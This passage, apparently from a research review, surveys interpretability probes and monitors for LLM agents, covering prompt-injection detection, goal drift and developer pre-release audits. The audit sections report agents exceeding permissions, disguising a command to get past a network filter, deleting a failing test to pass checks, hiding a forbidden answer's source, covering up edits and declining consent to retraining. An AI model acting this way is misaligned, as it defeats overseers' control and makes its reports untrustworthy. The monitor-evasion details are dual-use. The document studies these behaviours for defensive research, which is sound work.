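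The result is a reason for caution about transferring probes to attacks, but the probes were already weak on ordinary runs, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70. They had only 1,027 training records across all three models, and most predictions came from probes fitted to a single step number. Entropy also had an advantage because it is computed from the tool call itself, while the probe uses the activation just before the call. Bhandari and Lingthep don't know why the probe failed under system override.

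### False alarms among a million tool outputs

Even a probe that has avoided every shortcut will produce many false alarms if attacks are rare. Let $p$ be the share of tool outputs that contain an attack, $r$ the share of attacks the probe catches, and $f$ the share of harmless outputs it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a probe catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless outputs. If it checks a million tool outputs and 1% of them contain attacks, it raises 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about half the alarms are real. If only 0.1% contain attacks, it raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about one in twelve is real, even though the probe's AUROC is the same.

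Kale and Vishwanath's cost estimates assume an attack rate of 1%, which they note is higher than estimates for web pages but close to an estimate for résumés. At the default threshold, the standard probe would flag 315,000 of a million tool outputs in familiar applications, and the probe with matched negatives would flag 74,000. At the stricter threshold, they would flag about 20,000 and 21,000 respectively. Harmless instructions are common in office inboxes, and even at the stricter threshold the probe with matched negatives flags 12% of them, only slightly fewer than the standard probe's 14%.

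### Probes as a first filter

If every alarm stopped the email assistant, employees would soon turn the monitor off. Developers therefore tend to use a probe as a first filter and send the cases it flags to a slower, more accurate check, often another language model. At about one second per check, the 10,940 alarms in the illustration with rarer attacks would take about three hours, compared with 278 hours for checking all million outputs. Developers can set the filter's threshold fairly low because a false alarm only leads to a second check, while an attack the filter misses won't be caught later. The probe adds very little computation, since the agent's model has already computed the activations.

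*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic. It guards against jailbreaks that seek information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not against injections. A linear probe scores Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

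In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version in which a language model checked every exchange, although some of that reduction came from other improvements. In a separate test, a similar probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, which resembles the look-alike problem. But the probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

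In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their training data included hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a past data breach. These serve much the same purpose as Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes.

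Prompt length caused more trouble. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average. Probes that use the highest-scoring tokens caught nearly all of them, but one version also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

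Kramár and colleagues also tested a system that relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. This system had a lower error rate than either method alone when the language model handled about 8% of cases, though the uncertainty is large. An attacker who knows of a probe may adapt to it, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

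The main public figures from a developer on prompt injection are in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Many of the company's products run probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With reasoning on, the probes reduced the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4. The success rate against the older Opus 4.8 fell from 7.03% to 2.09%. The probes barely changed the rate against another model, Mythos 5 (0.45% to 0.41%).

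The probes made less difference when agents operated a computer through its graphical interface. Adding them changed the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.54% to 0.25% with reasoning and from 0.39% to 0.43% without it. The attacker broke one of 14 scenarios in all four conditions. Anthropic attributes the small increase to noise. These tests measured only attacks, so they don't show how often the probes flag harmless tool results.

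Some of Anthropic's products also offer an "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack then has to get past a check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. In browser tests across 129 scenarios, the attack success rate against Opus 5 fell from 3.70% to zero with auto mode on. Anthropic tested the two safeguards together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the probes.

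## What can be read about an agent's goal and tool choices over many steps?

An agent can fail without producing any single output that looks wrong. When the email assistant drifts from flagging complaints to archiving everything, each decision to archive an email may seem reasonable. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as emerging gradually from locally plausible actions. Most interpretability methods explain one output at a time. To catch drift from the agent's internals, an auditor would need to identify the goal the agent is pursuing and track it across hundreds of steps. Existing studies mostly read something narrower, such as the next action, and mostly on much shorter tasks.

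### Failures without a faulty output

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, divides agent failures into surface-level and trajectory-level ones. A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and what it observes after each. In a surface-level failure, the model writes something malformed or false at one point, such as when a web agent picks the right link but leaves out a closing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, every action can be well formed, but the agent decides to do the wrong thing. For example, an agent asked for a footballer's World Cup statistics from espn.com searches Google and ends up on Wikipedia. Goal drift is also a trajectory-level failure. The researchers accept that some failures will fall between the two categories.

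They argue that the usual methods rest on assumptions that agents violate. One is that a few components and input tokens account for the output, whereas an agent's decision may draw on many earlier steps. Another is that researchers can compare a run with a nearly identical one, but an agent's context changes after every action. The methods also leave out the environment, so they can't explain why the same computation succeeds on a website one day and fails the next. And if a wrong decision causes no visible trouble until many steps later, an auditor who examines the step where the run broke down is looking in the wrong place.

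### Drift that one agent takes over from another

The stock-trading experiments in *Inherited Goal Drift* show what such an auditor would have to explain. An agent manages the portfolio of a fictional hedge fund under a system prompt that tells it to maximise profit. Messages from stakeholders then press it to protect the environment instead, and no stock serves both goals. The researchers measure drift at step $t$ as

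$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the system prompt's goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, drifted from its goal, while all the newer models showed no drift or almost none. The researchers then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally made it worse, even though the system prompt still included the instruction to maximise profit. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right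 goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it. All the takeovers started from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so it's unclear how much the results depend on the details of that run.

A model's own earlier steps can have the same effect. When the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit.

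Some of the measured drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted in the takeover test only when the prompt didn't say that the goal applied to stocks the fund already held. Drift also depends on the environment. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room queue, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after a takeover under the same kind of pressure.

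How well a model followed the instruction hierarchy correlated poorly with how well it resisted drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt more often than Qwen3-235B, which drifted readily. So an auditor might learn little about drift from a probe for the outcome of system-user conflicts, like the ones Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained.

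The experiments recorded only behaviour, so they don't show whether a drifting model still represents the profit goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two possibilities. In "binding drift", the goal is still in the context, but the model loses the connection between the goal and what it is about. In "commitment drift", the intention is missing from later contexts. An auditor could often spot a missing intention by reading the prompt, whereas a lost connection would probably show up only in attention or activations. Qwen3-235B has open weights, so researchers could repeat the takeover on it and record activations at every step.

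### Committing to an action before writing it

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried the standard methods on a real agent. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the agent chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box the page didn't have.

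A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted these invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Steering along a probe's direction at the point where the model starts to specify the page element corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. When the same action lists were presented as numbered text instead of JSON, steering corrected 58%, so the direction seems partly tied to the list's format.

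Their other methods explained less. Adjusting selected attention heads and MLP layers fixed at most 8.9% of the invented actions. They applied an existing SAE, but the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues think this is because SAEs learn from ordinary text, which contains few examples of things like tracking a goal or committing to a strategy. That's plausible, but results from one SAE at one layer are weak evidence for it.

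The 0.80 shows that the model is already heading for an invalid action when it begins to write. The researchers suggest that this commitment may build up over earlier steps, but the probe reads each step separately, and no task lasted more than ten interactions. The probe also doesn't read the agent's goal. For example, an agent that invents a search box while looking for a used Tesla is still trying to do what the user asked.

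The study also shows why paired runs, such as an inbox with and without the injected line, are harder to use over many steps. To create pairs, the researchers removed the valid action the agent had chosen and ran the step again. The agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs could no longer be compared after one step. Damaging the action list within a step often had no effect. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its own history.

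Aghzal and colleagues therefore call for ways to construct comparable runs in changing environments and to track how a plan forms across steps. They also want benchmarks in which researchers know what triggered each failure, because researchers can't otherwise check whether an explanation of a failed run is right.

### Decoding an agent's map and plan

A navigation task avoids some of these problems because the researcher knows the goal, the surroundings and the best route. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, one move at a time. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and had to reach a marked goal square.

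The researchers first tried to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from activations taken just before and just after it reasoned. A probe received an activation and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1% of squares correctly and a small two-layer network 75.7%, so the model doesn't seem to store this information in a form that a linear probe can read well. The two-layer network tends to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, though its best guess is on average less than two squares from the real one, even on the largest grids.

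The researchers then used a small decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. They scored it by how often the first $N$ moves were all correct. Random guessing would get all $N$ right with probability $0.25^N$.

| What the researchers decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of the map | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.49% |

Reasoning thus makes the next move easier to decode but the map harder. Activations from after reasoning work better for decoding the first four moves, and those from before reasoning work better from the fifth move on. However, the decoder gets all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be expected to do so 0.1% of the time, but that is a low bar because agents often make several moves in the same direction. An auditor may therefore do better to read an agent's activations before it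 reasons to learn where it is heading, and afterwards to learn what it will do next. These results come from one model and one kind of task.

The model's moves mostly fit the map that the probe reconstructs, with 82.5% optimal on that map on average. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the moves fit the real grid slightly better overall, since about 87% were optimal there. Some of the matches are also probably luck, because only four moves are possible and often more than one is optimal.

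The causal evidence is even weaker. The researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the action. Changing a single layer at the kind of token where the probes read the map had no effect.

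The probes locate the goal square, but that isn't the same as identifying the agent's goal. The prompt marks the square, and reaching it is the task in every run, so a model could represent the square's position without pursuing it. In a separate behavioural test that comes closer to a conflict between goals, the researchers added a key that was useless because there was no door. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Decoding whether the agent is heading for the key or the square, before it moves, would test more directly whether probes can read a goal.

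### Predicting tool calls and their risk

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) uses SAE features to predict an agent's tool calls. Tatsat and Shater ran multi-step transcripts from a function-calling dataset through gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens before each action, encoded the averages with existing SAEs at several layers, and trained linear probes on the resulting features. One probe predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the tool call is low, medium or high risk. They also trained the same probes on the raw activations.

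| Model | Tool need, SAE features | Tool need, raw activations | Risk, SAE features | Risk, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.3% | 81.8% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 81.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |

Raw activations gave higher accuracy throughout. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this but argue that the SAE version lets an operator inspect which features led to a warning. The risk probe's features are at least suggestive, since several of the strongest in Gemma concern passwords and logging in. But the strongest features for tool need have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which would give an operator little idea of why the model needs a tool.

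The risk accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most calls in the test data are low-risk. A probe that always predicted "low" would have scored 88.8% on gpt-oss-20b and 86.7% on Gemma. The SAE probes did find 71% and 69% of the high-risk calls, respectively. But the risk labels come from keywords for types of tool, so sending an email always counts as high-risk, whether the email assistant is sending a reply the employee asked for or forwarding the accounts to a stranger.

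The tool-need labels come from the dataset's reference answers, so the probe predicts whether a step requires a tool, not whether the model will call one. This can help catch steps where the model should call a tool but doesn't. In a replay, gpt-oss-20b failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75% of these omissions. In the main test, it recognised 74% of all steps that needed a tool, so it seems to work about as well when the model is about to omit a call as when it isn't.

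Tatsat and Shater also ablated the probes' most important features on ten steps per model. Removing ten features reversed four of the ten tool-need predictions on gpt-oss-20b, while removing 200 reversed only one on Gemma. Removing random features had almost no effect. However, they reran only the probe after each ablation, not the model, so the test shows only which features the probe relies on. That result is expected, since the features were chosen for their importance to the probe. Tatsat and Shater say that showing an effect on the model's own tool calls would require changing the features while the model generates.

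On a second benchmark, without retraining, the tool-need probe agreed with the reference answers in 87.7% of steps on gpt-oss-20b and 77.7% on Gemma. The risk probe agreed in only 46.6% and 43.7%. Both probes assess the next action, and Tatsat and Shater leave planning and memory to future work. The probes score each step of a transcript separately, so an agent that drifts from its goal while making necessary, low-risk calls would not be flagged.

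### Finding the step where a run went wrong

After a failed run, an auditor may want to find the step that caused the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts of failed runs to small open models and trained a linear probe to pick out the earliest decisive mistake. The transcripts averaged 9 steps in one set and 29 in the other.

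In the shorter set, the probes found the right step in 37% to 48% of runs, depending on the model. The same models found it at most 24% of the time when asked directly. In the longer set, the probes' accuracy fell to between 18% and 29%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' activations contain information about the failure that their answers leave out. But larger models outperformed the probes just by reading the transcripts, and the best reached 52% on the shorter set and 39% on the longer one. Also, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the probed activations come from a model reading the transcript, not from the agent that acted.

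The same limit applies to the longest transcripts in this group of studies. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They then ran the transcripts, about 50,000 tokens each, through Gemma 3 27B and an SAE with 262,000 features. They used the features as tags for the text to track how the player's behaviour changed over training.

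Researchers compared one training run that improved with one that stalled. From the sixth training step, a classifier using 20 features could identify which run a game came from with an AUROC above 0.8, while the rewards didn't diverge until the ninth. Most of the signal came from a single feature for the tool call that ends a phase of the game, which the model in the stalled run never learned to use properly. Counting those calls in the logs might have given the same warning, but only if someone had thought to count them.

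Other features showed that the player was sending duplicate messages, which earned it a small reward. While investigating this, the researchers noticed that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. These findings are useful for understanding the player's habits, but they don't identify what it was trying to achieve in a given game. Yan and colleagues also split the text into chunks of 1,024 tokens before encoding it, so a feature can't directly reflect a plan that spans a whole game. Even these games are much shorter than many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

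### Following features over time in a robot

One monitor in robotics does track features across steps. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained SAEs on models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They named features from a list of concepts drawn up in advance, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it still fitted the feature on new runs. At each moment, the monitor uses how often each named feature has been active over several recent time windows, and how often it has switched on and off. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the monitor can report that the robot decided to close its gripper too early.

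On one of the models, the named features detected failures about as well as the full activations (AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.988). To test causation, the researchers fixed a single feature of another model at a high value while the robot was running. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the arm then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before. This is stronger causal evidence than any of the language-agent studies above provide for their features, but it concerns the robot's next movement and not its goal, which the instruction fixes throughout. The method also relies on labels for physical facts, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl, and drift in an email assistant is much harder to label.

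## What have developers found by inspecting agents before release?

A developer can study its own agents in ways that outside researchers cannot, because it has the weights, the training transcripts, and staff who use a new model for real work before customers do. Anthropic has published several accounts of what it found this way. The one that relies most on SAE features is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

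In most of the incidents, an agent met an obstacle while working on a user's task and broke a rule or exceeded its permissions to finish. No stranger's text had redirected the agent, unlike in the email assistant's problem with the fourth email. The agent kept pursuing the goal in its original instructions but ignored the limits that came with it.

### How rare the incidents were

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model internally. Automated reviews of transcripts gave these rates:

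| Behaviour | Setting | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining extra access after being blocked | Training | About 0.2% of episodes |
| Trying to get around network restrictions | Training | About 0.05% of episodes |
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Internal use | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Internal use | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Clear cover-ups of wrongdoing | Internal coding sessions | Under one in a million transcripts |

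Nearly all the significant incidents, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. The final version still sometimes tried to get around restrictions, but Anthropic found no clear cover-ups in it. Behaviour this rare is hard to rule out. Anthropic would need about three million transcripts without a cover-up to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in a million.

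Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour safety review before allowing wide internal use. The review missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only when staff later used the model under monitoring. Anthropic thinks this was partly because long sessions are hard to simulate. Much of the interpretability work therefore went into explaining known incidents. Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the agents were trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

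### Searching training transcripts for features

Anthropic also used features to look for problems nobody had noticed. It trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and listed concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on a task's scoring. An automated pipeline found features for each concept by comparing paired texts, much as the SAIF team did for ordinary instructions.

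Anthropic then sampled transcripts at intervals during training and recorded each feature's highest value anywhere in the transcript:

$$m_j = \max_t f_j^{(t)}$$

The pipeline flagged a transcript if $m_j$ was above the 99th percentile for a reference set of transcripts. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

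Passing the threshold is weak evidence of misbehaviour, so finding real problems depends mostly on the sorting and the human review. Each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the reference set, or 1,000 in every 100,000, whether or not the model misbehaves. Using the maximum also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged. If a feature passes the threshold by accident on one token in 100,000, independently each time, it will flag about 1% of transcripts with 1,000 tokens and about 39% of those with 50,000.

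In one episode the search turned up, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the agent looked through the file system for information about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security were active while an agent with a browser task found a way to run commands outside the tools it had been given.

A third episode is more ambiguous. A user's request involved deleting files, but a bug left the agent without a tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this workaround. Anthropic worries that rewarding such episodes could teach a model to ignore implied restrictions. But the solution was valid, and another reviewer might well have called this a false alarm.

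Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the search revealed, but it never used the features' values as a training signal. Rewarding low values could teach a model to misbehave in ways that the features don't detect.

### Rule-breaking that the text left unclear

Anthropic examined several incidents token by token. In one, a user asked the agent to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The agent said it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied that it had signed changes before. The agent then searched for credentials in places it was not supposed to look. A feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the search began and grew stronger as the search became more intrusive. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to meet the user's goal outweighed its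 assessment of the risk.

In another session, a safety classifier stopped the agent from loosening a permission setting. The agent wrote that the block was appropriate but immediately planned a way around it. The plan didn't mention secrecy or breaking a policy, but features for both were active as the agent wrote it. The classifier blocked the second attempt, and the agent then did the job properly.

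Two incidents involved a cover-up. In the first, an agent edited files it had no permission to edit and arranged for the evidence to disappear. It left a comment giving a harmless reason for this, and Anthropic considers the reason technically plausible. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time.

In the second case, the agent's instructions forbade it to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The agent submitted that answer without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the margin of error, writing in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the agent first saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating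 and having privileged information became active after the answer appeared.

This last case is the clearest, but the features add the least here because the agent's own reasoning shows that it wanted to avoid suspicion. They matter more in the first cover-up, where the written explanation seemed innocent.

### Steering destructive actions

To find out what makes an agent act destructively, Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files that the user wanted to keep. It cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there repeatedly, with and without steering.

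The researchers tried steering the model with SAE features and two simpler kinds of direction. They computed "emotion vectors" by comparing activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions, and "persona vectors" by comparing activations from models prompted to have different personalities. Of these, the emotion and persona vectors had reliable effects. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical".

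The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive emotion vectors had higher values before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model stopped to think, while the negative and careful ones had lower values. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think, which usually makes it consider the risks. Evidence from steering and from observation without steering agrees, which makes this finding more convincing than most of the feature readings. An auditor who looked only for sinister features could miss warning signs such as calm.

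### Why a "risky" feature can prevent the risky action

In the session with the missing credentials, Anthropic also steered the agent using an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code". When Anthropic weakened the feature, the agent pursued the task by ordinary means without considering the search. Moderately strengthening the feature also made the agent search less, because it more often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common, and only stronger steering led to refusals.

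Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. On this account, a small increase makes the action more salient, and a large one strengthens the judgement enough to trigger a refusal. As evidence, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion vectors closest to this feature are all negative and intense, starting with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But even the closest have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, which is a small overlap, though more than one would expect from random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

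This makes a high activation hard for an auditor to interpret. If a feature for leaking confidential files became strongly active in the email assistant, the assistant might be about to forward the accounts or to refuse. The steering experiments also added the direction at every token, whereas a feature in a normal run is active on only some tokens, so its role in the original session may have been different.

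The effect of a feature can also change during training. Anthropic found that this happened often in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. A steering result from an early version therefore may not hold for the released version.

### Intent, awareness or topic?

When a "concealment" feature is active, the model may intend to hide something. It may also represent its action as hiding without having that aim, or the text may just be about hiding. Anthropic's pipeline had to discard cases of this last kind, where the model was only reading or writing fiction about a concept. Code that removes evidence of a change may also resemble malware, whatever the reason for writing it.

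Two findings suggest that the features represent more than topics. In the database case, the worrying features appeared only after the agent had seen the answer, although the transcript had been about the same data throughout. Strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature produced refusals, which would be odd if the feature represented only a topic.

There is therefore decent evidence of awareness, but what the model is aware of varies. In the session with the safety classifier, Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in words, and its descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. In the credential search, Anthropic finds signs that the model represented its actions as unsafe, but no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

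Its summary of the cover-ups makes the stronger claim that the features indicate the models "were aware their actions were deceptive" even where the text was ambiguous. This is plausible for the database case, given what the agent wrote. For the other cover-up, a better test would be to have the agent do the same clean-up for an innocent reason and check whether the concealment features stay inactive. Kale and Vishwanath used comparable harmless look-alikes for injection probes.

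Intent is even harder to establish. The published steering results concern credential searches and destructive actions, so they don't show that the concealment features caused either cover-up. Anthropic also warns that its analyses used various early versions of the model and may not represent how the final one behaves.

### Natural language autoencoders

The tool that describes activations in words is part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published in May, explains how it works. The developer starts with three copies of the same language model. The first, the target, stays as it is and supplies the activations. The second, the activation verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a short text about it. The third, the activation reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to produce the original activation:

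$$\mathbf{h} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{text} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{\mathbf{h}}$$

Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer and the reconstructor together, rewarding them when the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is close to the original $\mathbf{h}$. At first the texts are uninformative and the reconstructions poor, but both improve with training. The method resembles an SAE, but its intermediate step is written in sentences, so nobody has to label features afterwards.

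But the score rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so training is unlikely to remove an invented detail that conveys the right general impression to the reconstructor. In one of Anthropic's examples, an NLA wrongly claimed that the input contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". An auditor can check such a claim against the transcript, but not a claim about what the model was thinking. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods.

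NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 200 tokens each, describing every token of a 50,000-token transcript would take 10 million tokens, so Anthropic describes only a sample of the transcript's tokens.

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. NLA descriptions also suggested that both models sometimes suspected they were being tested but didn't say so. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on problems from a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use by customers who had agreed to share their data.

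An agent may behave better when it suspects a test, which affects how far developers can trust an inspection before release. On an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed directions associated with being tested or monitored. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests from users. It was still less common than in two earlier Claude models without suppression.

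The main benchmark result for NLAs comes from a model that Anthropic trained to have a hidden motive. None of the AI auditors could see the training data. An auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools.

### Where the sparse autoencoder found nothing

In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It did not mention the deletion in its final report. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's texts referred to a grader who might penalise this, though the model never mentioned grading in its own text. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but no feature for awareness of a grader appeared.

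Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer's output because the theme came up so often, and suspects that its SAE was too small to learn the relevant feature. But the repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because one verbalizer reading similar activations could make the same mistake many times.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, provides a better check. SAEs again failed to detect awareness of graders. Anthropic suggests that its SAEs may lack the relevant features or that its way of interpreting features is inadequate, perhaps because the concept is complex. But simple directions, computed from pairs of prompts in which one mentioned grading and the other did not, broadly matched the NLA's results on which transcripts showed this awareness.

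Anthropic then steered a related version of the model away from these directions in coding exercises where the model had the most opportunity to exploit its grader. The model became less likely to say it had followed the user's instructions, and it earned less reward for its conduct. The steering mostly changed how the model presented its work and had little effect on its solutions. An agent's statement that it did what the user asked may therefore partly be a habit that pleases graders.

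### Monitoring every transcript

For the June model, Anthropic searched mainly with probes. It trained them to detect concerns such as dishonesty and cheating, and ran them on every training transcript for most of post-training. As before, Claude sorted the highest-scoring transcripts and staff reviewed the worst. Anthropic also gave a Claude-based investigator an NLA and told it to look for places where the activations did not fit the model's stated reasoning.

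One finding is closely related to whether an agent is still following its user. A user asked the model to search a collection of documents exhaustively. The model made one tool call, reported finding nothing relevant and stopped. A probe for "instruction violation" flagged the transcript, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. If the descriptions are right, the model abandoned the instruction because it wrongly believed it was running out of tokens, which the transcript alone would not have revealed. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often the probe is right.

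In another case, the system prompt forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it was just checking whether the network was reachable, then tried again with a disguised command. The NLA's output described the second attempt as a deliberate effort to get past the filter. A careful reader of the log could have reached the same conclusion, because the disguise was visible in the command.

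In a third case, the NLA's output could easily mislead. In a simulated conversation about its autonomy, the model calmly declined to consent to retraining and said it would not sabotage anything. The NLA's texts for the same passage included "weighing sabotage" and described the company as an adversary. Anthropic warns against reading this as the model's real position, because the subject of the conversation alone could have produced these associations. More generally, it says that an NLA alone shows which concepts a model associates with its situation, but not that the model is reasoning about them or acting on them.

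Anthropic used probes, an NLA and direct questions afterwards to measure whether the model suspected it was being tested. The results were only weakly correlated, so either the methods capture different aspects of this suspicion or some of them are unreliable.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes ten patterns the investigator found, mostly in an early version. In one, the model takes a consequential step the user did not request while internally representing the user as having approved it. If that reading is correct, the agent has mistaken its own idea for an instruction, an error related to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe. In another, the model deliberates at length about a harmful action that its activations suggest it has already chosen.

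The investigator worked on transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning, so the results don't show how common these patterns are. Anthropic says the patterns resemble those in earlier models and does not consider them signs of significant misalignment. The company has since replaced these models, as it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

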